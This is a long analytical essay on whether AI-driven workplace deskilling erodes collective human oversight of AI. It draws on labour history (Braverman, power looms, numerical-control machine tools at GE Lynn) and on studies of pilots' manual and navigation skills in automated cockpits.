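# Does workplace deskilling by AI weaken society's collective ability to oversee it?

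## The argument and the older debate about machines and skill

Deskilling is a loss of skill that follows a change in how people work. People can lose skill when they stop practising, and an employer can redesign a job so that it needs less skill. A lawyer who wrote supply contracts for ten years might now review drafts written by an AI system, changing a phrase here and there before approving them. In the first month, she would notice at once if a draft left out the clause on who pays for a late shipment, because she has written that clause dozens of times. After two years of approving drafts, she may still notice, or she may read the text carefully but miss what has been left out. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, uses a lawyer in much this position to argue that people stay competent to oversee AI only by practising the work that AI now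 does for them.

One lawyer's lapse is a problem for her firm and its clients. The larger worry is that the same thing happens in medicine, accounting, software and government at once, until few people outside the AI companies can tell whether the systems are right. That would weaken collective oversight, which is the combined ability of workers, professions, firms, researchers, courts and regulators to notice when AI systems are wrong and have them corrected. The argument that workplace deskilling weakens this oversight has four steps.

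1. People who use AI at work get less practice at the work itself.
2. With less practice they get worse at unaided checking, which means finding errors in a piece of work without help from the automated system that normally finds them.
3. These individual losses add up across workplaces, and understanding concentrates in a few organisations.
4. No substitute, such as an automated test, a second AI system or an outside auditor, makes up for the loss.

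The conclusion depends on all four premises. Lawyers could be losing skill without society getting worse at catching AI errors if, for example, insurers have started testing the contract-writing systems directly.

### What would count for and against each step

Whether AI reduces practice is the easiest part of the argument to observe. A firm could count how many contracts each lawyer drafts from scratch in a year, and how many a trainee drafts before qualifying. AI does not reduce practice where people use the time they save for harder work of the same kind. The case that it does reduce practice seems strongest for newcomers. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, says that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, while the same systems can deprive younger workers of the chance to learn by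 collaborating with experts. When newcomers fail to acquire a skill because a machine does the work through which people used to learn it, the result is called never-skilling. It damages a field's training pipeline, the junior work and instruction that produce its future experts, and the damage may stay hidden until the present experts retire.

Testing whether less practice weakens checking takes more care. Researchers would have to follow people who work with AI for a long time, switch the AI off, and compare how many known errors they find with how many similar people who never had the AI find. A drop like the one seen in a colonoscopy study of doctors working without their usual AI would support the claim. Slower or clumsier drafting would not, because a person may write worse but still check as well as before.

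The harm from deskilling also depends heavily on how much checking relies on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have from practice and cannot fully write down. The lawyer's sense that something is missing is partly this kind of knowledge. If most of her checking rests on it, no manual will preserve that skill. But the loss of practice matters much less if a two-page checklist catches nearly everything she used to catch.

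Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and miss what it does not flag, complicates any such test. The World Economic Forum piece describes a radiologist who works with a very accurate AI and, after the hundredth scan, drifts from evaluating the image to confirming the AI's reading. That radiologist may have lost no skill and might find every tumour with the AI turned off. So a missed error in everyday work is weak evidence of deskilling. The remedies also differ, because a better display may reduce automation bias, but restoring a skill requires practice.

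Individual losses of skill don't necessarily add up to a collective one. A legal system may still work well when many of its lawyers are slightly out of practice, because contracts pass through several hands and people who have forgotten different things can cover for each other. The losses add up if everyone forgets the same things, which seems more likely when everyone relies on the same few AI systems. Supporting evidence would be one kind of error getting past reviewers at many firms, or regulators being able to find qualified staff only among former employees of AI companies. The World Economic Forum piece makes a similar claim, that the European Union's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, but gives no staffing figures. Evidence against would be a stable core of specialists in each field who still do the work by hand, or AI tools that let more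 outsiders question the experts.

A fair assessment of substitutes for human skill compares whole systems. Suppose a firm's lawyers are out of practice, but with automated tests and a second AI the firm lets through fewer harmful errors than it did when its lawyers wrote everything. Its oversight has then improved despite the deskilling. But substitutes can also fail, and someone has to notice when they do.

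### Doing, checking and being able to act

Arguments about AI and deskilling often conflate three separate things: skill at doing the work, skill at checking it, and the access and authority to act on what one finds. Many people can hear a wrong note without being able to play the violin, and some excellent drafters are poor reviewers of other people's drafts. A lawyer who spots a missing clause may still be unable to do much about it, because a partner allows her five minutes per contract or because she cannot see the instructions the system worked from.

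European data protection law already treats knowledge and authority as separate requirements. As the World Economic Forum piece explains, regulators hold that a token human review does not exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

Sociologists make a similar division. Spenner (1990), in *Skill*, reports an emerging consensus that skill has two dimensions: substantive complexity, roughly how demanding the work is, and autonomy-control, roughly how much the worker gets to decide. A study can therefore report deskilling when workers have lost discretion but kept their knowledge. For oversight, lost discretion needs a different remedy from lost knowledge, because retraining doesn't help workers who know the right answer but lack the authority to give it.

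### Braverman and the loss of craft knowledge

The best-known argument that management deskills work comes from Harry Braverman, a coppersmith and steelworker who later became a socialist publisher. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) argued that modern management works by taking knowledge away from the people who do the work. He drew three principles from the writings of the engineer Frederick Taylor. Managers first gather what workers know about their trade and turn it into rules. They then reserve planning for their own department, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Finally, they use the resulting monopoly over knowledge to prescribe each step of the job and how long it should take.

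The motive is partly control and partly cost. An employer who splits a craft into simple tasks can give most of them to people who never served a traditional apprenticeship of three to seven years, and can pay them less. Employers deskill the job by design, and Adam Smith had described the effect on the person two centuries earlier, in a passage that John Bellamy Foster quotes in the introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book. Smith wrote that someone who spends a lifetime on a few simple operations has no occasion to use his understanding and loses the habit of using it.

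Braverman's remarks on checking are the most relevant to oversight. He writes that managers move planning, the inspection of work in progress and the assessment of results from the shop floor to the office, where staff keep a paper copy of every stage of production. On his account, the ability to judge the work survives but passes to a smaller group of people.

Braverman's thesis is strongest as an account of who holds the knowledge inside a single trade. He conceded that the effect on the working population as a whole is complicated, because technical and administrative jobs multiply and workers move into new industries. Much of his case also rests on what Taylor said managers should do, and managers do not always achieve what they intend.

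### The upskilling view

Upskilling is an increase in a person's skill, or in the skill a job requires, that comes with a new technology. The economists who think technology mostly has this effect accept that craftsmen lost out. Goldin and Katz (1996), in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, agree that the early factory probably lowered the demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. They divide manufacturing into installing and maintaining the machines, which skilled workers do, and using the machines to make the product, which less skilled workers do. Whether a new technology raises the demand for skill depends on which kind of work grows faster.

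In the nineteenth-century factory, the work left to people was tending machines. From the 1890s, more manufacturers adopted batch and continuous-process methods, in which materials such as flour or soap pass through the plant with little assembly, and electric motors took over much of the hauling. That left relatively more work for people who understood the equipment. Goldin and Katz found that from 1909 to 1929, industries with more capital per worker and more purchased electricity paid their blue-collar workers substantially more, and that in 1940 these industries employed better-educated ones. Car-making went through the whole sequence, from groups of craftsmen who fitted the first cars together by hand, to less skilled workers who assembled standard parts, to robotised lines that needed fewer operatives and more skilled machine crews.

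Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, extend the story to the United States across the twentieth century. Technology kept raising the demand for educated workers, and their pay depended on whether the schools kept up. The extra pay from a college degree fell sharply between 1915 and 1950, rose fast after 1980, and by 2005 was back at its 1915 level. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), however, infer in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* that growth in the relative demand for college workers has slowed. Widening pay gaps by education explain 75% of the rise in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 38% from 2000 to 2017.

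### Why the findings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, reviewed the research and found that results varied with study design. Studies of the whole economy suggested little net change in skill, while case studies of particular sectors showed larger changes in both directions. Spenner asked researchers to separate changes in the content of jobs from changes in the mix of jobs. A person's own ability is distinct from both.

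Suppose the lawyer's firm lets three trainees go, hires two engineers with doctorates, and keeps her on as a reviewer. The content of her job has shrunk, since she no longer drafts. Her ability may not have changed yet. The mix of jobs has moved upwards, because average schooling at the firm has risen. Three researchers could therefore correctly report deskilling, no change and upskilling at the same firm, depending on which of these they measured.

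Katz and Margo (2014) show in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* that between 1850 and 1910, the share of artisans in United States manufacturing fell while the shares of machine operatives and white-collar workers grew. Someone looking only at factories would see craft work declining. But in the economy as a whole, over roughly the same period, the share of low-skill jobs fell, the share of middle-skill jobs held steady and the share of high-skill jobs rose, largely because people were leaving farm work and services were growing.

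Job content is harder to measure, since a worker's education is a poor guide to what the job demands. Handel (2000), in *Trends In Direct Measures Of Job Skill Requirements*, used surveys from 1969 to 1985 that asked American workers how much schooling their job needed and how long an average person would take to learn it. In 1969 a quarter said eight years of school or less was enough, and that share then fell. Required schooling rose modestly overall, fastest among craft, lower blue-collar and service workers. Handel found no deskilling within broad occupational groups. The time needed to learn a job hardly changed between 1976 and 1985.

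This is evidence against a general version of Braverman's thesis, but it has limits. Handel acknowledges that workers asked how much schooling their job required may have partly reported their own. A category as broad as "craft workers" can hide the disappearance of a particular craft. The surveys also end in 1985, before most of the spread of office computers. *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, a study of the American communications industry, found that jobs were upgraded between 1950 and 1980 and then began to decline, and that jobs in the more automated workplaces were less autonomous and less demanding.

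The sociologist Paul Attewell took the case against Braverman furthest. In *The Deskilling Controversy*, Attewell (1987) criticised the thesis's theory, evidence and methods, using the computerisation of clerical work to illustrate the problems with its methods. In *What is skill?*, Attewell (1990) attributed some of the deadlock to rival schools defining skill very differently. However, *The Concept of Skill*, another review of the field, observes that theorists had tended to dismiss the deskilling thesis although the findings remained equivocal.

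A more basic problem for studying oversight is that pay records and surveys of job requirements don't show how well a particular person can still check work without the machine.

### From wages and control to oversight

The older debate was about wages and control at work. Goldin and Katz asked why the pay gap between graduates and non-graduates narrowed and then widened, and Braverman asked how workers lost control over their own labour. Answering those questions does not settle whether anyone can still catch a machine's mistakes. A lawyer's salary may keep rising as long as clients want a human signature, even if she has become worse at spotting a missing clause. A poorly paid inspector who handles the product every day and has the authority to stop the line can be an excellent check.

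With AI, the knowledge may also end up somewhere else. In Braverman's account, the firm's own planning staff had studied the work closely. A law firm that rents an AI system may have no such staff, and when its lawyers stop drafting, no one else there takes it up. The company that built the system may not employ anyone who knows supply contracts either.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The closest earlier version of this worry came from outside the debate about wages. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied people who run industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they can and leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

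Problems begin when an operator has to take over manual control. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Yet when an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant, and the work requires more skill than usual.

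Knowledge declines along with manual skill. People most easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that a working understanding of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results, so people do not retain classroom teaching without practice. There was already concern in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills, a problem now called never-skilling.

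Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Having the operator keep a log does little to help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Worse, the operator must judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better or faster than the operator does. Bainbridge concluded that the operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable in a general way, and called the task impossible.

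The paper's remedies are a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Simulators can't be programmed with faults that nobody has anticipated. The most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators have the least to do. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

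This applies only partly to the lawyer. Many of the worst problems in a control room come from having minutes or seconds to act, and Bainbridge says that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A lawyer can put a contract aside and come back to it later. The points about memory and learning apply better, especially to the trainee who joins the firm this year without a decade of drafting experience. But the paper is an argument based on studies of process control and cockpits, and it gives no estimate of how fast the ability to check fades or how much practice would maintain it.

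## Power looms and machine tools: where craft knowledge went

The payroll books of a Massachusetts cotton mill show how long nineteenth-century workers took to learn to supervise one machine, the power loom.

In weaving, the warp threads run lengthwise between two beams, and a shuttle carries the weft thread back and forth across them. A hand weaver raised some of the warp threads to open a gap, threw the shuttle through, beat the new thread tight against the cloth and began again, letting out warp and winding up cloth as the work advanced. The weaver also set up the warp and coated it with starch to strengthen it. All this took practice, and as Crawford (2018) notes, the quality of the cloth depended on the weaver's skill.

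*More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008), an economic study of American cotton weaving, lists the tasks the first power looms took over: raising the threads, throwing the shuttle, beating the weft, letting out warp and winding up cloth. Other mill workers prepared the warp, often with new machines. The mill weaver replaced empty bobbins, mended broken threads and dealt with shuttles that jammed or flew out of the loom. A skilled weaver could tend two looms.

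A weaver's skill showed in the share of time her looms ran. In Bessen's model, that share is the running time between stoppages divided by the sum of that running time, the time the loom sits idle before she reaches it, and the time she takes to fix it. Suppose a bobbin lasts five minutes and takes 12 seconds to replace. If the weaver is already at the loom when the bobbin runs out, the loom runs 96% of the time. If she is busy at another loom and needs 48 seconds to arrive, it runs 83% of the time. Broken threads and jams lower the share further, and a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time.

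### Learning to mind three looms

The Lawrence Company in Lowell recorded each weaver's monthly output from 1833 to 1855. New weavers improved quickly at first and then more slowly, over six months or longer. Those who started on three or four looms took longer than those who started on two. In 1842, during a depression, the company moved its weavers from two looms to three. They could not keep up, so the Lowell mills slowed the looms by about 15%. Loom speeds and output per loom took roughly a year and a half to recover.

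By 1855 the average weaver in the room Bessen studied tended 3.4 looms, up from 1.8 in 1835, and produced about 13 yards of cloth an hour, up from 7. Output per weaver grew by 2.9% a year, even though the company did not replace the looms until 1867. Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of that growth to inventions and other technical changes, and about 0.1 to the mill substituting machines for labour as wages rose. He attributes most of the rest to what weavers learned on the job.

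Some historians of Lowell argue that output per weaver rose because the company made the women work harder. Bessen accepts that tending three looms may have taken more effort. But the company left the pay per yard unchanged for the first months, so weavers had the most to gain from extra effort in the summer of 1842, and output per weaver showed no clear rise until early 1844. That timing fits learning better than exertion. Still, Bessen arrives at the large figure for learning by ruling out other causes, so it would include the effect of anything he failed to measure.

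The weavers learned mostly how to check. They had to anticipate stoppages, catch a fault before it ruined much cloth, and decide which loom needed them first. The published version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), reports that better workers spent less time monitoring the looms. The weavers acquired this skill by minding power looms, without first becoming hand weavers.

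That is evidence against a simple version of the argument about AI, that people cannot check work they have not learned to do by hand. But the weavers' conditions were unusually good for learning. A bobbin on one of these looms ran out about every seven minutes and a weft thread broke about twice an hour, so a weaver practised dozens of times a day and saw at once whether she had fixed the problem, while Bainbridge's control-room operators might wait months for a fault.

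Mills also used mechanical devices as substitutes for watching the looms. The weft fork stopped the loom when the weft thread broke or ran out. Without it, the loom kept running, and the weaver might have to wind it back by hundreds of passes of the shuttle. According to Bessen, the fork reduced the skill needed to run several looms, because a slow response did less damage. Devices that stopped the loom when a warp thread broke were less cost-effective on coarse cloth, since mills needed extra labour to thread them and to prepare a stronger warp.

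When the mills switched to three looms per weaver, they lost about 15% of a year's output per loom while weavers learned, so the switch made sense only if weavers stayed long enough for the mills to recover the loss. Bessen (2003) found in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* that literate workers learned the new technology faster but local workers stayed longer, and that the mills increasingly hired local people, including illiterate and Irish workers. The earlier workforce had been mostly literate farm girls who stayed only for a time.

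In *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (2011), Bessen concludes that mechanisation removed some of the weaver's skills and made the rest more valuable. But Bessen (2015) writes that factory pay stagnated for decades until mills standardised skills and training, and that weavers' wages then rose sharply relative to other workers' in the late nineteenth century.

The gains also went largely to different people. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write that several hundred thousand skilled artisan weavers in Britain lost their livelihoods to a smaller number of power-loom workers on lower pay. *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes how factory spinning created a "golden age" for hand weavers by producing more yarn than the existing weavers could use, and how that age ended in poverty and unemployment. A country can have plenty of people able to tell when a loom is going wrong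 even though most of those who knew the old craft have been ruined.

### Taylor's slide rules

Much of the machinist's knowledge moved from the shop floor to an office. A machinist at a lathe holds a cutting tool against a spinning piece of metal. He chooses the speed at which the metal passes the tool and the feed, which is how far the tool advances with each turn. Cutting too fast overheats and blunts the tool, and cutting too slowly wastes time. Before 1900, machinists made these choices from experience, helped by the sound of the cut and the look of the chips.

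Frederick Taylor, whose principles Braverman later attacked, had trained as a machinist. In 1880, at the Midvale Steel works in Philadelphia, he began experiments on metal cutting that went on for 26 years. In *On the Art of Cutting Metals*, his 1906 address to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Taylor reported between 30,000 and 50,000 recorded experiments, which had turned more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel into chips. He identified twelve variables that affect the right cutting speed, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool, the depth of the cut and how long the tool must last before regrinding.

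The resulting formulas took far too long to solve in the middle of a job. Taylor's colleague Carl Barth put them on special slide rules that gave an answer in under a minute. A planner could now find the speed and feed for a given job on a given lathe and send them to the shop on an instruction card.

This only partly fits Braverman's account of managers collecting workers' knowledge. Machinists had never known some of what the planning office knew, because nobody had run the experiments before. The slide rules probably gave better answers than many machinists did, at least for metal of known and even hardness. But a casting may have a hard spot that isn't on the instruction card, and the machinist was still at the controls and could respond when the tool reached it.

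### Two ways to make a tape

After 1945, engineers tried to make machine tools run without a worker at the controls. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984), a history of automatic machine tools, follows two competing methods for doing this.

The first was record-playback. At General Electric in Schenectady, New York, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee built a system that recorded a machine tool's movements on magnetic tape while someone operated it by hand or a stylus traced a pattern. Playing the tape back made the machine repeat them. They demonstrated the system in 1947, and it reproduced the originals to within a thousandth of an inch, about as well as the pattern-following machines then on sale. An engineer could cut out the pauses in which the machinist measured the part, and re-record any sections that contained mistakes.

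With this method, nobody had to put the machinist's knowledge into words. Peaslee pointed out that the tape also captured adjustments the machinist made without thinking, such as small corrections for wear. A company today might capture its best workers' skill in a similar way by training an AI system on their conversations with customers. But the tape could not capture the machinist's reasons for his adjustments, so if the next tool wore differently, the machine would repeat a correction meant for the first one.

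The second method was numerical control. A programmer used the drawing of a part to calculate the positions the cutting tool had to pass through, then coded them as numbers on a tape, along with the speeds and feed rates. No machinist had to make the part first. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method with Air Force money and demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

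The people selling record-playback also promised employers fewer skilled workers, although Noble leans toward treating it as the craftsman's technology and numerical control as the manager's. Holmes's boss called record-playback a multiplier for the few outstanding machinists. Kurt Vonnegut, then a General Electric publicist and later a novelist, observed that a company would not have to spend time training a new generation of machinists, which would have been deliberate never-skilling.

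Noble answers that every new or redesigned part needed a new recording, so skilled machinists would have kept a role in production and their unions would have had a strong claim to the programming. This seems right for shops that changed products often. But in a plant making the same few parts for years, a handful of machinists could have recorded everything and then retired.

### Why numerical control won

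Noble argues that record-playback lost to numerical control mainly because it left too much power on the shop floor. General Electric had just been through a bitter strike in early 1946, when workers closed all its plants nationwide and won a raise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. The company responded with a tougher bargaining policy and tighter discipline. Earl Troup, an engineer there, said the problem with record-playback for management was that the machinist still decided the speeds, the feeds, the number of cuts and the output. Numerical control, he said, gave those decisions to management.

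Some of Noble's witnesses were speaking thirty years after the event, when the argument about automation and labour was well under way, but he also has documents from the time. Soon after the MIT demonstration, a consultant at Arthur D. Little wrote to one of the project's engineers to welcome "emancipation from human workers". Noble collects enough such remarks that it is hard to doubt many managers wanted this, though whether their wish decided the outcome is a separate question.

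Noble's own account contains much evidence for a technical explanation. The motors and controls introduced small errors during both recording and playback, and these compounded. The equipment used roughly two hundred electronic tubes, which worried people who ran machine shops. At the early demonstrations, the engineers could not yet record slowly and play back fast. A recording was also limited to what a machinist could do by hand.

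That last limit mattered for aircraft. ASME (1958), the mechanical engineers' society, explained in its magazine that supersonic aircraft and missiles had to be very strong for their weight, so manufacturers wanted to machine whole sections from one piece instead of riveting parts together. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a machine that could control five directions of movement at once, at speeds beyond an operator's ability, so a machinist couldn't record the movements by making them himself. The builder Giddings and Lewis won the contract with a record-playback design that recorded from patterns, but later switched to computer-prepared tapes.

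Cost is a weaker explanation for the early years, because numerical control was the more expensive option. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, argued in 1951 that recording motion would be much cheaper for machine tools, since it needed no high-speed computer. The Canadian inventor Eric Leaver, who had built a similar recorder, had rejected numerical methods as too costly and complex. Edwards lost the argument. The Air Force had already put money into MIT's digital computing, and it subsidised the machines that aircraft companies bought. General Electric sold its controls only to machine-tool builders, so most of the small workshops that might have wanted a recorder never heard of one.

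For complex aircraft parts, then, numerical control would probably have been adopted even in a country without unions. For the ordinary brackets and shafts that made up most metalworking, Noble has a better case that subsidy and managers' preferences closed off a workable alternative. But he cannot show that record-playback would have succeeded with the same funding, because nobody funded it that heavily.

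### The experiment at Lynn

Managers expected numerical control to let them run a shop with less-skilled workers. Noble describes what happened when managers at General Electric's aircraft-engine works in Lynn, Massachusetts, acted on that expectation.

The plant had a long-running dispute over pay for the operators of its automatic lathes. In January 1965 the union struck for 28 days and won a higher rate, but the production problems continued. Tapes contained programming errors, machines stood idle, and the lathes could not produce good parts unattended because tools wore down and castings arrived rough and uneven. Operators compensated with the override, a control that let them change the programmed speed and feed during a cut.

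Management measured success by "tape time", the share of time a machine ran under the control of its program, and set a target of 80%. Operators who stepped in to save a part lowered the figure, and supervisors accused them of holding back production. But supervisors also accused operators of sabotage if they left the program alone and it made scrap, even though they could hit the target that way.

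Management had some grounds for suspicion, because operators also used the overrides to set their own pace. They sometimes ran slow cycles during time studies, stretching a twenty-minute job to an hour and a half. An engineer who didn't know the work well could not tell a necessary correction from a deliberate delay. Management considered locking the overrides but decided against it because good parts depended on them. Meanwhile, many operators stopped volunteering help. Some said that if the company treated them as button-pushers, they would work like button-pushers. They left broken tools alone and let machines smash into the work. The section with the plant's most advanced equipment had its highest scrap rate and lowest productivity.

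In 1968, after the company had installed 52 of these machines at a cost of more than $5 million, a management study team concluded that the main problem was how the company had designed the operators' jobs. The team proposed an experiment called the Pilot Program, which began that autumn with seven lathes, 21 operators and three lead workers. The group had no foreman. Its members received a 10% bonus, paid training in numerical control, and an 18-minute overlap between shifts so that they could tell the next shift about problems. They were to test new tapes, check printouts of the programs for errors, inspect the first part from each run and suggest changes.

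The operators took to it quickly. They worked with programmers to correct tapes and with planners to correct instruction sheets, and they devised new cutting paths. Noble also mentions that parts from the rough-cutting departments got worse because the program had drawn away some of the best machinists there.

The program has serious weaknesses as a test of whether skilled operators improve automated production. The operators were volunteers on higher pay. The union asked for the existing figures on scrap and idle time so that it could measure any improvement, but the company said it did not have them. The company was also abolishing piecework, a system of payment by output under which many Lynn machinists earned well, and it used the program to make that change easier to accept. Noble reports that the company refused to extend the program to conventional machines, and that managers asked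 how far the workers wanted to take it but were unwilling to go that far themselves. Lynn does show fairly clearly that managers had been wrong to treat checking as unnecessary before the program, since the machines needed a lot of it.

### Plants where operators wrote the programs

Lynn was one large plant making engine parts for the military, and critics complained that Noble generalised from such places. In December 1984 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from B. Kuttner, who ran a computer tool-and-die company in Michigan. He wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, small firms that make varied parts to order. Numerical control, he said, suited batches of roughly 50 to 2,000 pieces. He had never seen a shop adopt it successfully without an experienced machinist in control, and he thought the machinist now planned the cut as well as making it.

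James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that no figures he had seen supported the 90%. A 1983 trade survey found that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment. They also had 60% of all machine tools, so the new machines were no more concentrated in big plants than machine tools in general. Fallows thought Noble had overstated the idea that automation almost inevitably deskills workers, but he expected Kuttner's description to fit better as prices fell and more small shops bought the machines.

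Broader surveys support the view that the technology did not determine who programmed the machines. Maryellen Kelley, a researcher on industrial work, surveyed American metalworking plants in the 1980s and published an analysis in the *American Sociological Review* in 1990. Operators routinely wrote programs in some plants, while managers kept them from doing so in others. Small plants were more likely to let operators write programs. By this time many machines had their own small computers, so operators could enter or edit programs at the machine, which had been impractical with the early tapes.

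Arndt Sorge, Malcolm Warner and their colleagues compared factories in Britain and West Germany that used these newer machines. They matched plants by size and product, so that differences in technology would not explain differences in jobs. British firms tended to give programming to a separate planning department. German firms more often let foremen and operators do some of it. Their planners and shop-floor workers also had more training in common, since many had served the same kind of apprenticeship. In both countries, larger plants and those making larger batches were more likely to have separate programmers.

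These comparisons weaken the idea that automation itself deskills workers more than they weaken Noble's claim that managers chose who would hold the knowledge. In some ways they support Noble's claim, because managers with similar machines chose differently. But surveys of who writes programs don't measure how many bad programs went undetected, and a plant where operators program may simply be making easier parts.

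### Who could tell that a program was wrong

If a programmer miscalculates a position, another programmer can find the error by checking the program's numbers against the drawing. But a program can match the drawing and still set a speed too high for a particular casting or a worn tool. To catch that kind of error, someone usually has to watch the cut, listen to it or measure the part.

The designers of the early machines disagreed about whether the machines needed a skilled operator. The MIT engineers reported that a full-time operator would contribute nothing to the cutting. One of their collaborators told Noble that they preferred law students to trained machinists as operators, because machinists distrusted the numbers and tinkered. This preference in effect selected for automation bias. Murray Kanes, who helped design a rival control system at the manufacturer Bendix, wanted operators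 to have an override because engineers and programmers make mistakes, and using it could save time and parts. The experience at Lynn supports Kanes's view.

New experts did appear. UNIDO, the United Nations industrial development agency, expected numerical control to create skilled jobs for programmers, electronics maintenance staff, systems analysts and service technicians. It wrote that a programmer must understand how cutting speed, feed, depth of cut, tool life, vibration and the shape of the cutting edge affect one another. That covers much of what Taylor had studied and what a good machinist knew by feel. So the knowledge stayed in industry, and programmers added geometry and computing that few machinists had. But programmers who stayed in the office missed the small surprises that regularly came up when cutting real metal.

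Separating the program from the machine could also spread errors further. In 1956 the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop told readers that a tape made at a planning desk in one city could be sent by telephone to anywhere in the world and start production immediately. Any mistake on the tape would be sent with it, whereas a machinist who misread a drawing under the old arrangement spoiled only the parts on his own machine.

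Metalwork is much easier to check than the work in many of the jobs that AI now does. Anyone with a gauge can find out whether a shaft is the right diameter, without knowing how to program or run the lathe that made it. At Lynn nobody disputed that the machines were producing scrap, and the Air Force, which had subsidised them, was complaining about it. But the company blamed the operators for the scrap until 1968, when it accepted an explanation that, by Noble's account, they had understood for years.

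## Pilots and reactor operators: professions that must keep practising

The lathe operators at Lynn stayed in practice because their machines kept going wrong, but the autopilot on a modern airliner works so well that a pilot can go years without flying by hand for more than a few minutes at a time. Researchers have directly tested what these skilled pilots can still do without automation by switching it off in a simulator.

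### What the cockpit automation does

A flight director calculates the control movements needed to hold the planned course and shows them as bars on the pilot's main display. An autopilot makes the movements itself, and an autothrottle sets the engine power. With the autopilot off, a pilot can still follow the flight director's bars. In what pilots call flying on raw data, they turn off the flight director too and work out each correction from the heading, height and speed on their instruments.

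Other systems do work that pilots once did in their heads. Before departure the crew enters the route into a flight management computer as a series of points, with a height and speed for each. The computer tracks the aircraft's position and, at each point, sets course for the next. An alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies failures and often recommends a remedy.

Pilots are supposed to check the computer's decisions as it makes them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that when the computer chooses where to begin the descent, the crew should confirm the choice with a rough calculation of their own. Skipping the calculation usually causes no trouble, because the computer is usually right. But a pilot who skips it still has to take over when the automation fails or disconnects.

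### Hands remember better than heads

In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. Casner and colleagues started from this result and asked whether years of automated flying would affect pilots' skills in a similar way.

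Researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator at NASA. All 16 had practised flying on raw data, without the flight director's steering cues, early in their careers, but only two said they still did so even occasionally. Their hand-flying was still mostly sound. During the arrival at the airport they missed 4 of 48 speed targets with the autopilot on, 11 when they followed the flight director by hand and 7 on raw data, but these differences were not statistically significant. They struggled more in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the hand-flown conditions.

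The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate with radio beacons and a paper chart, a method they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 made at least one significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height on the chart. Four read out an instruction to descend but didn't descend. Nearly all of the pilots remembered how to tune the radios, but they had lost track of where they were and what came next.

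The researchers also disabled the alerting system without telling the pilots and then made instruments fail, so the pilots had to check the instruments without its help. When one altimeter began to lag, every pilot said something was wrong. But five did not look at the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned height. When the researchers blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.) Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

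These pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but much worse at working out the cause. Practice did not obviously help, since the seven who said their airlines sometimes made them practise with confusing instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and that this practice does not carry over to others.

The study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them on the same tasks years earlier. The second pilot in the simulator also had orders not to point out problems, although a real co-pilot would. The researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This might mean that following along with the computer preserves the skill, as Casner and colleagues suggest, or that easily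 distracted people navigate badly.

### Recent practice counts for more than experience

Two larger studies examined whether pilots who had recently flown by hand were better at it. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline on an approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Pilots' total flying hours had no significant relation to their performance, but those who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month (the range was zero to ten) held their airspeed more steadily. Ebbatson calculated dozens of correlations, so a few would look significant by chance, but the airspeed correlation is strong enough to take seriously.

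All 66 pilots had just passed their annual licence check in the same simulator. The examiner still rated 22% of them as tolerable but weak, meaning they were safe enough to fly but not an example to others. Pilots of widely varying ability can evidently pass a periodic test.

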